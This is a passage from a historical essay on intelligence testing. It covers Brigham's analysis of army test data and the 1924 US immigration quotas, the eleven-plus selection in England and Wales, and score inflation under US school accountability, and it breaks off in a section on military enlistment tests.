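| Over 20 | 73% | 14.56 | 11.93 |

The Alpha average rose by 1.10 points over the whole range of residence. Brigham gave the Beta gain as 1.11, but he measured it only as far as the men with sixteen to twenty years' residence. Over the whole range it was 0.82. The difference is small, and his critics made the better objection that Beta was not free of language and culture. If living in America made men better at both tests, both averages would rise, as they did.

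Other psychologists had already found signs of this. In 1921 G. C. Myers compared Beta scores with progress in an army educational programme. The scores predicted progress less well for speakers of foreign languages. Many of them did better than expected, so Beta had apparently underrated them. Rudolf Pintner, who later praised Brigham's book, had found a considerably smaller gap between children from immigrant and native homes on a test without language than on the Binet-Simon.

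Brigham's comparison also left out most of the rise. The overall average rose by 2.41 points, more than twice the gain on either test, because the longest-settled men had mostly taken Alpha and men who took Alpha scored higher. Suppose the newest arrivals had kept their own average on each test but taken the tests in the same proportions as men with over twenty years' residence. Their overall average would have been about 12.8 instead of 11.41, which would have closed more than half of the gap with the longest-settled men. Which test a man took depended largely on whether he could read English, so most of the rise was tied to the factor that Brigham thought he had excluded.

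Brigham relied on the army's common scale to make results from the two tests equivalent. Statisticians had built that scale from the special group of 1,047 men from English-speaking countries. Another 4,893 men who had also taken both tests averaged 10.8 on the scale from their Alpha results and 12.2 from their Beta results. Brigham replied that the army had counted only the Beta results of these men, and he calculated that even if a quarter of the newest arrivals graded on Alpha should have taken Beta, the correction would be only 0.06 points. This answers the charge that Alpha had penalised many newcomers, but it does not show that Beta was fair to the 68% of them who took it.

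### Countries and races

Men born in England averaged 14.87, compared with 13.88 for men born in Germany, 12.32 for Ireland, 11.34 for Russia, 11.01 for Italy and 10.74 for Poland. The groups overlapped considerably. About one English-born recruit in three scored below the native-born average, and one Polish-born recruit in eight scored above it.

Maurice Hexter and Abraham Myerson attacked nearly every part of the book in 1924, and one of their weaker points was that the samples from individual countries were too small to give statistically significant results. There were only 129 Belgians, but there were 4,009 Italians and 2,340 Russians, and the gap between the English and Italian averages was 43 times its probable error, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it. Percy Davidson and Young made the better objection that the recruits did not represent the population. Davidson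 noted that the army's list of occupations left out independent farmers and businessmen. The probable error does not account for an unrepresentative sample or a test that is harder for one group than another.

Brigham then regrouped the nations by race. He took the division into Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean races from Madison Grant's *The Passing of the Great Race*, and estimated what percentage of each country's "blood" came from each race. He apologised for making these estimates "as a novice in the field of anthropology". Young replied that informed anthropologists had long since abandoned Grant's "mythical race hypothesis". Bagley pointed out that American states with more "Nordic blood" had lower average scores.

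Some of Brigham's own examples did not fit his argument about intermarriage. He considered Germany and Switzerland mixtures of Nordic and Alpine, yet German recruits had scored well and he admired Swiss government. He explained that the Slavs then arriving probably belonged to a different branch of the Alpine race. He also wrote in extreme terms about intermarriage with Black Americans, whose presence he called "the most sinister development" in the continent's history. Horace Mann Bond, a Black educator, reviewed the book in *Crisis* in 1924. Facing History & Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions* reprints his warning that such tests had in many cases become propaganda, and his advice that every Black student should learn in detail how they worked.

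Brigham himself thought that changing the immigration law would achieve little. He wrote that American intelligence would decline even if all immigration stopped, and that it was more important to prevent "defective strains" already in the country from reproducing.

### How psychologists received the book

Edwin Boring had helped to analyse the army data, and Brigham thanked him for reading the manuscript and for "invaluable assistance" with the section on years of residence. But in the *New Republic* of April 1923, Boring rejected that section's conclusion. He listed five other explanations for the scores and wrote of Brigham that, if one had to judge, "the chances are that he is wrong". He thought the data pointed in Brigham's direction but were too poor to justify recommending legislation.

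Others liked the book. Pintner called it logical and careful, and a note in the *Pedagogical Seminary* recommended it to statesmen. Floyd Allport thought that fear of seeming prejudiced had made reviewers timid, though he too considered the book's study of race "in no sense authoritative". Lewis Terman wrote in 1922 that recent immigrants from southern and south-eastern Europe were "distinctly inferior mentally" to those from the north. He conceded that the southern Europeans might have come from lower social classes, and he asked for a minimum mental standard for immigrants from every country. In December 1923 he told the American Psychological Association that nobody could yet say for certain whether such traits came mainly from endowment or environment.

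Snyderman and Herrnstein conclude that testers were at least reluctant to use tests to restrict immigration, and perhaps firmly opposed to it. Reviews of Brigham's book do refute the common story that psychologists accepted it without protest. Their conclusion about testers' attitudes is harder to accept, because Yerkes had publicly recommended the book to legislators and Terman wanted to exclude immigrants who fell below a mental standard.

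### Lippmann and Terman

The argument had already reached the general public. In six articles in the *New Republic* in late 1922, Lippmann examined the claim that psychologists had found a way to measure everyone's inborn intelligence. He did not object to all testing. In one article, *The Abuse Of The Tests*, Lippmann (1922) agreed with Terman that something was wrong with schools in which a third to a half of the children failed to advance at the expected rate, and he thought tests might help considerably in sorting children into classes.

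Lippmann objected to what people inferred from the results. He observed in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) that it is easy to mistake the test for something like a foot rule because its results are numbers. Like Binet, he denied that it was one, because nobody had isolated intelligence as people had isolated length. A test ranked people by their success with certain problems, and someone still had to show that those problems called for intelligence and that the intelligence was inborn. Without that evidence, he feared, testing would grow from an administrative convenience into "a basis for hereditary caste", as he put it in a passage that The New Republic later reprinted.

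Terman replied in the same magazine in December 1922, mostly with ridicule. He compared Lippmann to William Jennings Bryan, the politician who campaigned against the theory of evolution. He said psychologists would hardly care to debate the validity of their tests with Lippmann. Lippmann had suggested that the first years of life might strongly affect later scores. Terman answered sarcastically that someone had better study the effects of different kinds of baby talk and pacifiers on IQ. In January 1923 Lippmann wrote back that he hated the impudence of claiming to judge a person's fitness for life in fifty minutes.

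Terman was right that some of the questions required expertise. Whether doubling the time limit changes the ranking of recruits is a technical matter, and the army's experiment contradicted the popular complaint about it. But Lippmann had found a real mistake in Terman's standard for the average adult, and understanding it took no training in psychology. He also challenged the inference from scores to heredity, which psychologists had not settled among themselves. Within months Boring, whose expertise Terman could hardly question, published similar doubts about heredity in the same magazine.

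Part of the dispute was about democracy. History Matters explains that if experts could confidently assign a man to his place in the army, and by extension in life, there seemed to be less room for the American belief in rising through hard work. Psychologists can estimate how often a given score leads to a wrong prediction, but they have no special authority to decide how many wrong predictions a country should tolerate when it sorts citizens or refuses immigrants.

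### Intelligence as what the tests test

In June 1923 Boring tried to make the argument more precise by proposing that measurable intelligence should, to begin with, mean simply the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. He started from the observations that people differ greatly on such a test, cannot change their scores very much by retaking it, and rank in roughly the same order on another test.

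Boring meant the definition as a starting point for researchers to extend as they learned more, though people often quote it as if it were a joke or an admission of defeat. Its advantage is that nobody can add to the meaning of "intelligence" without saying so. The army's report had similarly defined intelligence as the ability shown by consistent scores on all the types of examination. Brigham quoted the army's definition with approval and then drew conclusions about inborn ability, which it does not cover.

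The definition leaves open the most disputed questions, including whether the capacity is inborn, how much it matters outside the examination room, and which tests count. If two tests disagree, as Alpha and Beta did for the 4,893 men who took both, the definition gives two intelligences and no way to choose between them. Boring observed that people keep roughly the same order from one test to another, but this is also true of people who have had similar chances to learn what the tests require, and whether immigrants had had those chances was in dispute.

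### Brigham's retraction

Brigham later developed the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a college admissions exam. *Inventing The SAT* (Owen, 1984) traces the test's origins. In a 1930 *Psychological Review* article reviewing the testing of immigrant groups, Brigham declared his own earlier study "without foundation".

Newer research on how the parts of a test correlate had persuaded Carl Brigham that Alpha's eight parts did not measure a single ability. Two men could get the same total by being good at different things, so the total had no clear meaning. Putting Alpha, Beta and the individual examinations on one scale and treating the results as interchangeable was even less justified, and all his comparisons of immigrant groups had depended on that scale. He also concluded that psychologists should give a test in a country's language only to people who have had equal opportunities to learn it.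 He applied this to the children of immigrants too, if their families spoke another language at home.

In 1924 Hexter and Myerson wrote that Brigham's case "collapses like a house of cards". Six years later, Brigham wrote that his study, with its theory of racial differences, "collapses completely". He had decided that existing tests could not compare the groups, which is close to what Boring had told him in 1923, but he had not found that all the groups were equally able. By then the quotas had been law for six years, and they lasted until 1965.

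### The quotas of 1921 and 1924

Congress first limited European immigration by nationality in 1921. It allowed each country an annual quota equal to 3% of the people born there who were living in the United States at the 1910 census. Brigham complained that the new law still favoured "Alpine" immigrants, who he estimated would make up 45% of those admitted.

The 1924 Act cut each nationality's quota to 2% of its residents counted in the 1890 census, taken before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. Italy's quota fell from about 42,000 a year to fewer than 4,000. Scholastic Upfront's *Who Gets To Be an American?* puts the new annual limit at 165,000, compared with more than a million arrivals in 1907. The Act also barred the Japanese and almost all other Asians. From 1929 a new formula based quotas on the estimated national origins of the whole population.

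### The case that the scores mattered

Leon Kamin argued in 1974 that the army data and Brigham's book played a decisive part in the debate before the Act. Stephen Jay Gould wrote in 1981 that the debates in Congress "continually invoke the army data". Others have repeated the claim for general readers. For example, Rethinking Schools' *An Untold Story of Resistance* says that witnesses at the House immigration hearings frequently referred to Brigham's book.

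Kamin had evidence. Francis Kinnicutt of the Immigration Restriction League told the Senate immigration committee in February 1923 that Brigham's book was the most important ever written on the subject. The committee's chairman, LeBaron Colt, thanked him for a copy and said every member ought to read it. The House committee printed a letter on mental tests for immigrants, a report by a eugenics committee and a letter from a group of patriotic societies. Harry Laughlin, a biologist and the House committee's appointed eugenics expert, included army test results in a report he presented in March 1924.

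### What Congress said about the tests

Snyderman and Herrnstein reexamined these documents and found much less about testing than Kamin and Gould had suggested. The Act's 32 sections contain no reference to intelligence, feeble-mindedness or testing. The printed letters and the eugenics committee's report went into the record with little introduction, and the two researchers found no later mention of them in the hearings or floor debates.

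Colt's full remarks also give a different impression from Kamin's quotation. Colt told Kinnicutt that the Athenians of the age of Pericles and the builders of the Roman Empire were not Nordic. He called the book very able, but said of the army tests that "we can not take them as a real test". He also admitted that he had examined the book only superficially.

Laughlin devoted six of his report's 206 pages to intelligence. When asked what a practical examination for immigrants would look like, he said that mental tests were reliable if supported by individual and family records, but were not yet an absolute criterion of natural intelligence. No committee member commented on his statements about immigrants' intelligence. On the House floor, John J. O'Connor of New York called the report the greatest joke book of the session.

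The House and Senate debates on the bill fill more than 600 printed pages, in which Snyderman and Herrnstein found only one exchange about test results. On 8 April 1924, Sam McReynolds of Tennessee said that the army's tests had shown much greater mental deficiency among the foreign-born than other statistics suggested. He credited the work to the "Intelligence Division of the War Department", although Yerkes's psychologists had belonged to the Surgeon General's office. Emanuel Celler of New York replied later that day that states with more foreign-born residents did not have higher rates of mental deficiency among their recruits, and nobody answered him. In 1965, Celler co-sponsored the law that abolished the national quotas.

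Supporters of the bill talked mainly about cheap labour and racial inferiority. For statistics on the quality of immigrants, they usually cited the foreign-born share of people in prisons and asylums. Senator Arthur Capper of Kansas said that immigrants made up 20.63% of people in such institutions and 14.7% of the population. The majority report of the House committee gave many reasons for excluding "inferior" immigrants, but test scores were not among them. The omission is informative because legislators who openly defended "racial homogeneity" had no obvious reason to hide test results they found persuasive.

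Snyderman and Herrnstein acknowledge that their review of the hearings was not exhaustive, and they could not find a statement by Madison Grant that Kamin had quoted from a Senate hearing. Speeches also do not show everything legislators had read or what lobbyists had told them in private. Even so, Gould's claim about the debates was wrong. Davis (1983), another of Gould's critics, draws on a review in *Science* by the psychologist Franz Samelson, who objected that no psychologist had testified before Congress.

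### Influence through the eugenics movement

The historians Steven Gelb, Garland Allen, Andrew Futterman and Barry Mehler replied to Snyderman and Herrnstein in 1986. They argued that the testers had exerted influence through the eugenics movement, which leading testers supported and which sought to control who could reproduce and who could enter the country. A search of speeches for references to test scores could easily miss this influence. Albert Johnson, who chaired the House immigration committee and gave his name to the 1924 Johnson-Reed Act, was a leading member of the Eugenics Research Association.

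Mezzano (2009), in *'Not the race of Dante'*, considers support from eugenicists essential to the passage of the Act. In his account, the most influential idea was "like produces like", which was much simpler than any test. Biologists were already showing that heredity was more complicated, but their work was difficult, uncertain and little known outside universities. Herbert Jennings of Johns Hopkins was the only professional biologist to contest Laughlin's testimony to the House committee.

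Mezzano traces the testers' influence to some years before the army scores existed. Henry Goddard corresponded closely with the eugenicist Charles Davenport, and his book on the Kallikaks, a family whose supposed feeble-mindedness he traced through several generations, helped to persuade readers that trained experts could recognise mental defects that other people missed. Mezzano thinks this made it respectable to link mental ability with immigration restriction. This route of influence is plausible but less direct than the one Kamin proposed, and the army scores have only a secondary role in it.

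Miller (2023), in *Eugenics and the Immigration Restriction Movement in the Progressive Era*, also holds that eugenicists led the campaign for restriction. But Miller notes that many historians recognise the eugenicists' influence and still see the laws chiefly as a natural response to the arrival of large numbers of poorer people.

### Cause, justification or little difference

The claim that army data caused the Act has the least support. Congress adopted national quotas in 1921, two years before Brigham's book, and it excluded the Japanese in 1924 without any army scores for them. The quotas went by birthplace, so they admitted low scorers from England and refused high scorers from Poland. Test results would most naturally suggest testing each immigrant and refusing those below a cutoff. Terman had asked for something of this kind, but Congress did not adopt it.

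There is better evidence that the data helped to justify restriction. Kinnicutt and Laughlin both used the data before congressional committees, and Yerkes offered them to legislators as facts. Facing History & Ourselves' *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores* similarly describes the book as confirming prejudices that many people already held. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who admired Gould's book, guessed that the scientific evidence simply let some people do "with better conscience" what they would have done anyway.

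If Bernstein was right, the scores could have helped to justify the Act without making much difference to whether it passed, which seems the most likely answer. Restriction had strong support before the scores appeared, and its supporters in Congress hardly used them. None of the examples that Snyderman and Herrnstein take from Kamin shows a legislator changing his position because of a test result. The public debates do not show that the scores won over hesitant members or made the 1890 census easier to defend, though private letters might.

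## School selection in England and score targets in America, 1944 to 2015

The American quotas of 1924 were based on birthplace, so an immigrant's own test score did not decide whether he could enter. In England and Wales after the Second World War, a child's own marks in an examination called the eleven-plus, taken at about the age of eleven, usually decided which kind of secondary school the child attended. Children who passed went to grammar schools, which prepared them for public examinations and sometimes for university. Most of the others went to secondary modern schools, where the majority left at fifteen without a national qualification.

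### Burt and the interwar reports

Before the war most grammar schools charged fees. In *Secondary education for all* (2023), Comprehensive Future, a group that campaigns against selection, notes that most of these schools were not very selective and usually admitted children whose parents could afford the modest fees. Poorer children competed for a limited number of free or reduced-price places, and in the 1920s some local authorities added intelligence tests to that competition.

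The Board of Education's Consultative Committee reviewed intelligence tests in the *Hadow Report* (1924). Cyril Burt, psychologist to the London County Council, wrote its appendices on norms and correlation. The committee's *Spens Report* (1938) based its account of children's mental development on a memorandum by Burt. It described general intelligence as "innate all-round intellectual ability" and called it probably the most important influence on a child's classroom work. Psychologists assured the committee that tests could measure intelligence approximately, and that it was usually possible to predict a child's final level at a very early age.

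The committee argued for separate schooling because it believed that the ratio of a child's mental age to actual age stayed about the same as the child grew. A child with a ratio of 0.75 is one year behind at four, two at eight and three at twelve. The committee concluded that by eleven, children differed so much that sorting them into different classes was no longer enough, and they needed different types of education.

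The committee's own account did not fully support this conclusion. The committee described mental growth as continuous and suggested "administrative and other reasons" for moving children at eleven. It also reported that early prediction worked only for general intelligence, not for particular aptitudes. Yet it wanted grammar, modern and technical high schools, and a measure of general ability could not identify the children suited to technical work.

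*The Norwood Report* (Secondary School Examinations Council, 1943) gave a different justification, that pupils were of academic, technical or practical kinds. It favoured primary teachers' judgment, with tests as an optional supplement. Burt objected that children differed mainly in general ability and did not fall into three mental types. The system that followed combined Norwood's three types of school with a ranking of pupils that made sense only under Burt's theory.

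### Selection without a law

The Education Act of 1944 made secondary education free for everyone. It required authorities to offer variety suited to pupils' "differing ages, abilities and aptitudes" (quoted in New Left Review's *The Learning Revolution*), but it did not name three types of school or require a test. The Ministry of Education set out the three types in a pamphlet, *The Nation's Schools* (1945). Labour Party members were furious, and the minister, Ellen Wilkinson, withdrew the pamphlet. Officials pressed for the same policy, which reappeared in Wilkinson's *The New Secondary Education* (1947), published after her death.

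Few authorities built many technical schools. An MP had predicted in a debate recorded in Hansard (1939) that the technical high school was "likely to be stillborn". Most children therefore went to either a grammar school or a secondary modern, and they understood this as passing or failing.

Each authority ran its own procedure, typically with papers in English, arithmetic and verbal reasoning. The verbal reasoning paper was an intelligence test under another name. Many authorities bought their papers from Moray House, a teacher-training college in Edinburgh. Examiners converted each mark to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, allowing for the child's age in months, and added the three results. The authority then offered places starting with the highest totals. For children near the cutoff, it might also consider school records, head teachers' reports or an interview.

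### Places and cutoffs

The cutoff depended on the number of grammar school places. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, an authority with places for 10% of its children has to set the cutoff at about 119. The cutoff falls to 113 with places for 20%, and to 104 with places for 40%. Provision in the 1950s varied about this much, from roughly one child in ten in some areas to more than four in ten in others, so a child who scored 110 could fail in one county and pass in another. Provision was generally highest in Wales.

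Sex also affected a child's chance of a grammar place, because some areas had inherited more places for boys than for girls. Girls tended to do better in the examination at eleven, so authorities that ranked the sexes separately refused some girls whose marks would have earned a boy a place. Birmingham still had fewer selective places for girls than for boys in the 1980s, and in 1989 the House of Lords ruled that this was unlawful discrimination.

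More places would have lowered the cutoff, but in Hansard's *Grammar schools premature leaving*, the minister David Eccles argues that admitting a larger share of children to grammar schools makes it more likely that some will find the course too difficult. That is a reason to limit places, but it cannot explain why the limit should be four times as high in one area as in another.

### Coaching

Parents bought practice books and hired tutors, and some primary schools drilled their pupils for the examination. In the early 1950s Philip Vernon, a psychologist at the University of London, reported that this preparation raised scores considerably, which it should not have done if the verbal reasoning paper measured inborn ability. He and other researchers found gains of around 5 IQ points after a single practice test, and of 10 to 15 points when children had both coaching and practice. Scores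 rose mostly in the first few hours of preparation and then levelled off.

Gains of this size could decide many cases. Where 20% of children got places, about 23% scored within ten points below the cutoff, so a ten-point gain could have lifted more children over it than there were places. If everyone had gained ten points, the cutoff would have risen by ten, but when only some children were coached, the others lost places to coached children of similar ability. Vernon therefore suggested giving every child a little practice, and some authorities did so.

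The coaching studies made it hard to argue that a particular score, such as 112, directly measured a child's inborn capacity. They did not show that heredity was unimportant, since children can differ for inherited reasons and still all improve with practice.

### Simon's critique

Brian Simon, a former schoolteacher and a Communist who lectured at Leicester, attacked the whole theory behind intelligence testing in a 1953 book. He argued that scores predicted school success because testers kept the questions that separated pupils who did well at school from those who did badly, and that children from educated homes had advantages both in the tests and at school. He also thought that selection produced the evidence that seemed to justify it. A boy whose secondary modern taught no foreign language and entered nobody for public examinations would look unsuited to academic work at fifteen, even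 if he could have done well at another school.

In a thesis at Glasgow, Macdonald called the link between test scores and social class one of the best documented facts in mental testing, though psychologists still disagreed about what explained it. Simon gave a reason why tests might predict school marks without measuring anything inborn. Research of the period generally found that verbal reasoning papers were among the best predictors of grammar-school work, and Simon's argument does not contradict this. The later dispute was therefore mostly about how many mistakes even a good predictor would make.

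### How many children went to the wrong school

Suppose 1,000 children compete for 200 grammar school places, and the right children to admit are defined as the 200 who would do best there. If the authority fills every place, the numbers of wrong admissions and wrong refusals are always equal, because each child admitted by mistake takes a place from one of the 200. For example, if it admits 61 children from outside this group, it has to refuse 61 from inside it.

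The total depends on how closely the selection mark agrees with later performance. The table assumes that both follow bell curves.

| Correlation of mark with later performance | Right admissions | Wrong admissions | Wrong refusals | Misplaced per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 40 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| 0.70 | 113 | 87 | 87 | 174 |
| 0.85 | 139 | 61 | 61 | 122 |
| 0.95 | 165 | 35 | 35 | 70 |

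A correlation of 0.85 is very high for any educational forecast. The authority could fairly claim to have placed 88% of the children correctly, though a lottery would have placed 68% correctly. Three in ten grammar school places would still have gone to the wrong pupils.

*Admission to grammar schools* (1957), by Alfred Yates and Douglas Pidgeon for the National Foundation for Educational Research, an independent research body, also estimated the actual error in selection at about 10% to 12% of the age group, even with good methods. In Hansard's *11 plus selection* (1958), the Labour MP Edward Short put the number at 78,000 children for 1955 and asked what the government would do to correct "this appalling error". Edward Boyle, a junior education minister, replied that the researchers had been careful not to say that 78,000 children were receiving an education unsuited to their capacities.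 He accepted that the research was important evidence but thought Short's question "puts more weight on it than it can really bear".

Boyle's argument had some merit, because many misplaced children must have been close to the cutoff, where correctly and incorrectly placed pupils differed little. He said schools of all kinds should offer similar courses to pupils near the borderline, but many secondary moderns did not yet do so. A difference of a mark or two could therefore still decide whether a child had the chance to take public examinations.

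In theory, authorities could correct their mistakes by transferring children at about thirteen. Eccles told the Commons, according to Hansard, that in recent years 1% to 2% of thirteen-year-olds in Essex had moved from modern schools to grammar or technical schools, and that hardly any had moved the other way. At a correlation of 0.85, about 6% of the age group would be wrongly refused a place. If Essex was at all like the example, transfers corrected at most a third of the wrong refusals and almost none of the wrong admissions.

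More evidence came from children whom grammar schools had refused. From 1951 pupils could take the new General Certificate of Education one subject at a time, and some secondary moderns began to enter their older pupils. By the end of the decade these schools were entering many thousands of pupils a year, many of whom passed papers designed for grammar schools. Their results showed that failure at eleven was a poor guide to how much a particular child could achieve, but could not show how often children had been wrongly refused, because these pupils had chosen to stay on at school.

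The evidence on whether a grammar school place improved a borderline child's results is much more recent. FFT Education Datalab's *The lucky children who just get into grammar schools* (2015) follows pupils from just over 500 primary schools in areas that still had grammar schools. Those who narrowly got in did not appear to achieve more than classmates who narrowly missed. By then both groups could take the same national examinations, so the result is weak evidence about 1955, when many secondary moderns entered no pupils for national examinations.

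### The case for the tests

Defenders of the eleven-plus compared it with the other ways of filling grammar school places. Fees had favoured families who could pay. The Spens committee proposed that head teachers interview a middle group of candidates for special places, and The Spectator (1939) noted that the committee itself expected charges of favouritism. The marker of a printed test did not know whose child had written the answers.

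Practical successes also supported their case. Godfrey Thomson, who later produced the Moray House papers, devised his first tests in 1921 for Northumberland, which wanted to find able children in village schools that never put anyone forward for a scholarship. In the 1950s the sociologists Jean Floud and A. H. Halsey found that working-class children's share of grammar school places in south-west Hertfordshire had fallen after the area dropped its intelligence test. The finding is more persuasive because Halsey was a leading critic of selection.

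The evidence suggests that tests shared out scarce grammar school places more fairly than interviews or teachers' recommendations would have. Opponents could accept this and still object to the scarcity, or to sending children to separate schools so early. By the early 1960s that had become the main disagreement, and some of the system's former defenders had changed their position. A British Psychological Society inquiry, which Vernon edited, accepted in 1957 that upbringing and schooling affect measured intelligence. In 1963 Boyle, by then minister of education in a Conservative government, wrote that all children should have an equal opportunity of "acquiring intelligence", a phrase at odds with the Spens Report's account of ability as innate.

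### The reform of 1965 and the dispute over Burt's data

In July 1965 the Labour education secretary, Anthony Crosland, issued Circular 10/65, asking local authorities to end selection at eleven and submit plans for comprehensive schools, which take pupils of all abilities. The circular had no power to compel them, but most complied over the following fifteen years. Some English areas kept their grammar schools and still have them.

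Burt was later accused of fraud in his studies of identical twins brought up apart, whose similarity is evidence of how much heredity contributes to differences in IQ. He reported a correlation of 0.771 on a group test for 21 pairs in 1955, and exactly 0.771 again for 53 pairs in 1966. In the early 1970s Leon Kamin pointed out that such agreement was highly improbable. In 1976 the *Sunday Times* journalist Oliver Gillie accused Burt, who had died five years earlier, of inventing data and perhaps two of his co-workers. Burt's biographer Leslie Hearnshaw, who had begun as an admirer, concluded in 1979 that he had committed fraud. Two books published around 1990 argued that carelessness and lost records could explain much of the evidence, and the dispute has never been fully settled.

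The disputed twin papers appeared mostly after the Act of 1944, which does not fit the common story that a fraud created the eleven-plus. The coaching gains, the misplacement estimate, the differences in provision between areas and the evidence that tests predicted grammar-school results all came from people other than Burt. The twin data mattered more to his claim that class differences in passing largely reflected inherited ability. Even a correct figure for heritability would not have shown that a child should go to a separate school, or how many places a county should provide.

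### Tests with consequences for schools

American schools also used tests to place individual children, including in special classes, but from the 1970s state governments increasingly used scores to pressure schools. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) begins its account with minimum competency tests, which pupils usually had to pass to graduate from high school. At least 29 states had such requirements by the end of the 1970s. Cutoffs were low and pupils could retake the tests many times, so one scholar described the policy as "legislated as a lion but implemented as a lamb". In the 1990s several states began to reward or penalise schools and teachers based on their pupils' results.

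The psychologist Donald Campbell had warned in the 1970s that the more decisions depend on a numerical indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. One of his examples came from Texarkana, where private contractors were to be paid according to how much children's test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators where teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value once the scores became the goal.

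Score inflation occurs when scores rise more than the ability they are taken to measure. Cheating can cause it, but so can honest teaching, if teachers drill pupils on the kinds of question a test always includes and neglect the rest of the subject. To detect it, researchers compare scores on the test that has consequences with scores on one that nobody has a reason to prepare for. In America they usually use the National Assessment of Educational Progress, or NAEP, a federal programme that began in 1969. It tests samples of pupils, gives each pupil only some of the questions, and reports no results for individual pupils or schools.

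### Kentucky

Kentucky introduced a new state test, KIRIS, in 1992. The state offered millions of dollars in bonuses to teachers at schools that improved enough, while other schools risked penalties such as outside intervention (Education Week, 1998). Scores rose quickly. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

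In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron then investigated how much of the improvement was real. In fourth-grade reading, state scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while Kentucky's NAEP scores had not risen. In mathematics, state scores rose by between half and two-thirds of a standard deviation from 1992 to 1996, roughly four times the NAEP gains.

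Another RAND study, reported in Education Week (2000), estimated that Kentucky's average NAEP gain was 1.36 percentile points a year between 1990 and 1996, among the ten highest of 44 states. Over four years, that would move an average pupil up by about 0.14 of a standard deviation, a worthwhile improvement but far smaller than people had inferred from the state's own test.

### Texas

Texas tested pupils in grades 3 to 8 and grade 10 with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, or TAAS. Pupils had to pass it to graduate, and their scores affected the evaluations of teachers and principals. Teachers gave the test to their own classes. The state published the questions afterwards, and each year's version closely resembled the last. Newspapers and politicians talked of a "Texas miracle".

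Klein, Hamilton and colleagues compared the gains on the two tests in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000). Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 of a standard deviation, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, much the same as in the rest of the country. A rise of 0.4 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 66th, and a rise of 0.15 only to the 56th. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas did well even on NAEP, with gains of 0.25 to 0.43, but its TAAS gains were larger.

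The two tests even showed opposite trends in the gap between white and black pupils. On NAEP, the gap in fourth-grade reading was a full standard deviation in 1998 and had widened slightly since 1994. On TAAS, it was about half as large and shrinking fast. The state's education commissioner had publicly credited Texas with closing the gap. Klein and colleagues suspected that schools with many poor and minority pupils were spending the most time on narrow preparation, and that some of the best pupils were already too close to the maximum score to improve much.

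They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after TAAS. Pupils who did well in TAAS mathematics tended to do well on a mathematics test with written answers (a correlation of 0.46). Correlations are usually higher between school averages, but across the 20 schools this one was only 0.02. The written mathematics test and a science test, neither of which had consequences, correlated 0.78 across the same schools. TAAS scores still distinguished stronger pupils from weaker ones but gave almost no information about which schools were better. The schools were an unrepresentative sample from one part of the state, and the researchers declined to generalise from them.

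In Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, a critic replied that pupils would improve more on a test built around their state's curriculum than on a general one. This is a fair objection to treating the whole difference as inflation. Koretz and Hamilton accepted a version of it in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains* (2003), and concluded that a simple comparison with NAEP is useful only when the trends differ greatly. In Texas reading they differed by a factor of two or three, and the curriculum explanation would hold only if "reading" meant something very different in Texas than elsewhere. The explanation also fits Kentucky poorly, because the state's test designers had drawn on NAEP's specifications.

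### After No Child Left Behind

Congress extended this kind of accountability to the whole country in the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001. States had to test every pupil in reading and mathematics each year in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school, and were supposed to make all of them proficient by 2014. Each state chose its own test and its own cutoff for proficiency. Because schools answered for the percentage of pupils above the cutoff, they had a reason to concentrate on pupils just below it. Ho and Polikoff call this triage and list it among the side effects of accountability, along with score inflation, a narrower curriculum and cheating. The 2014 target proved unattainable, and the federal government began granting waivers in 2011. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 kept the annual tests but gave states much more control over what happened to low-scoring schools.

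*Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimated how far state test and NAEP results diverged across the country between 2009 and 2024. While a state kept the same test, its scores on that test rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than its NAEP scores every two years. Earlier studies put the difference at about 0.08, both for four states in the 1990s and for 26 states between 2003 and 2005. The Texas reading gap was at least 0.16 over four years, or 0.08 every two years, and about twice that for some groups.

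Inflation may not explain all of the remaining difference, since state tests and NAEP still cover somewhat different material. State trends are also useful evidence of progress. Reardon and colleagues estimated the correlation between state and NAEP trends at 0.74 to 0.83 after allowing for error in both. NAEP tests so few pupils in each state that its two-year trends have a reliability of only 0.45. In some cases, a state's own scores, corrected for their upward bias, gave a better estimate of progress than NAEP did.

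## Enlistment cutoffs in the US military, 1950 to 2025

Researchers could detect score inflation in American schools because NAEP gave them a second measurement. Since 1950, the armed forces have mostly relied on one screening test, the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT). Between 1976 and 1980, an error in the test's scale let in several hundred thousand recruits who should have failed.

### The test and its categories

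The Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) replaced the group tests of the Second World War, which had succeeded Alpha and Beta. *History of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) 1974-1980* (Fischl, Hoshaw and colleagues, 1980) traces the AFQT to the Selective Service Act of 1948, which made a minimum test score a condition of service. The first versions covered vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial relations. Today the score comes from four parts of a longer battery, the ASVAB: arithmetic reasoning, mathematics knowledge, word knowledge and paragraph comprehension. The other parts, on subjects such as mechanics and electronics, help place recruits in jobs.

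The AFQT score is a percentile. The first reference group was the 11,694,229 men, including officers, on duty on 31 December 1944, so a score of 30 meant a man had done at least as well as about 30% of the wartime forces. In 1984 the Pentagon switched to a sample of young Americans tested in 1980. Officials group the percentiles into categories, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) sets out in *Future Servicemember Preparatory Courses*.

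| Category | Percentile | Official view of trainability and job performance |
|---|---|---|
| I | 93 to 99 | Above average |
| II | 65 to 92 | Above average |
| IIIA | 50 to 64 | Average |
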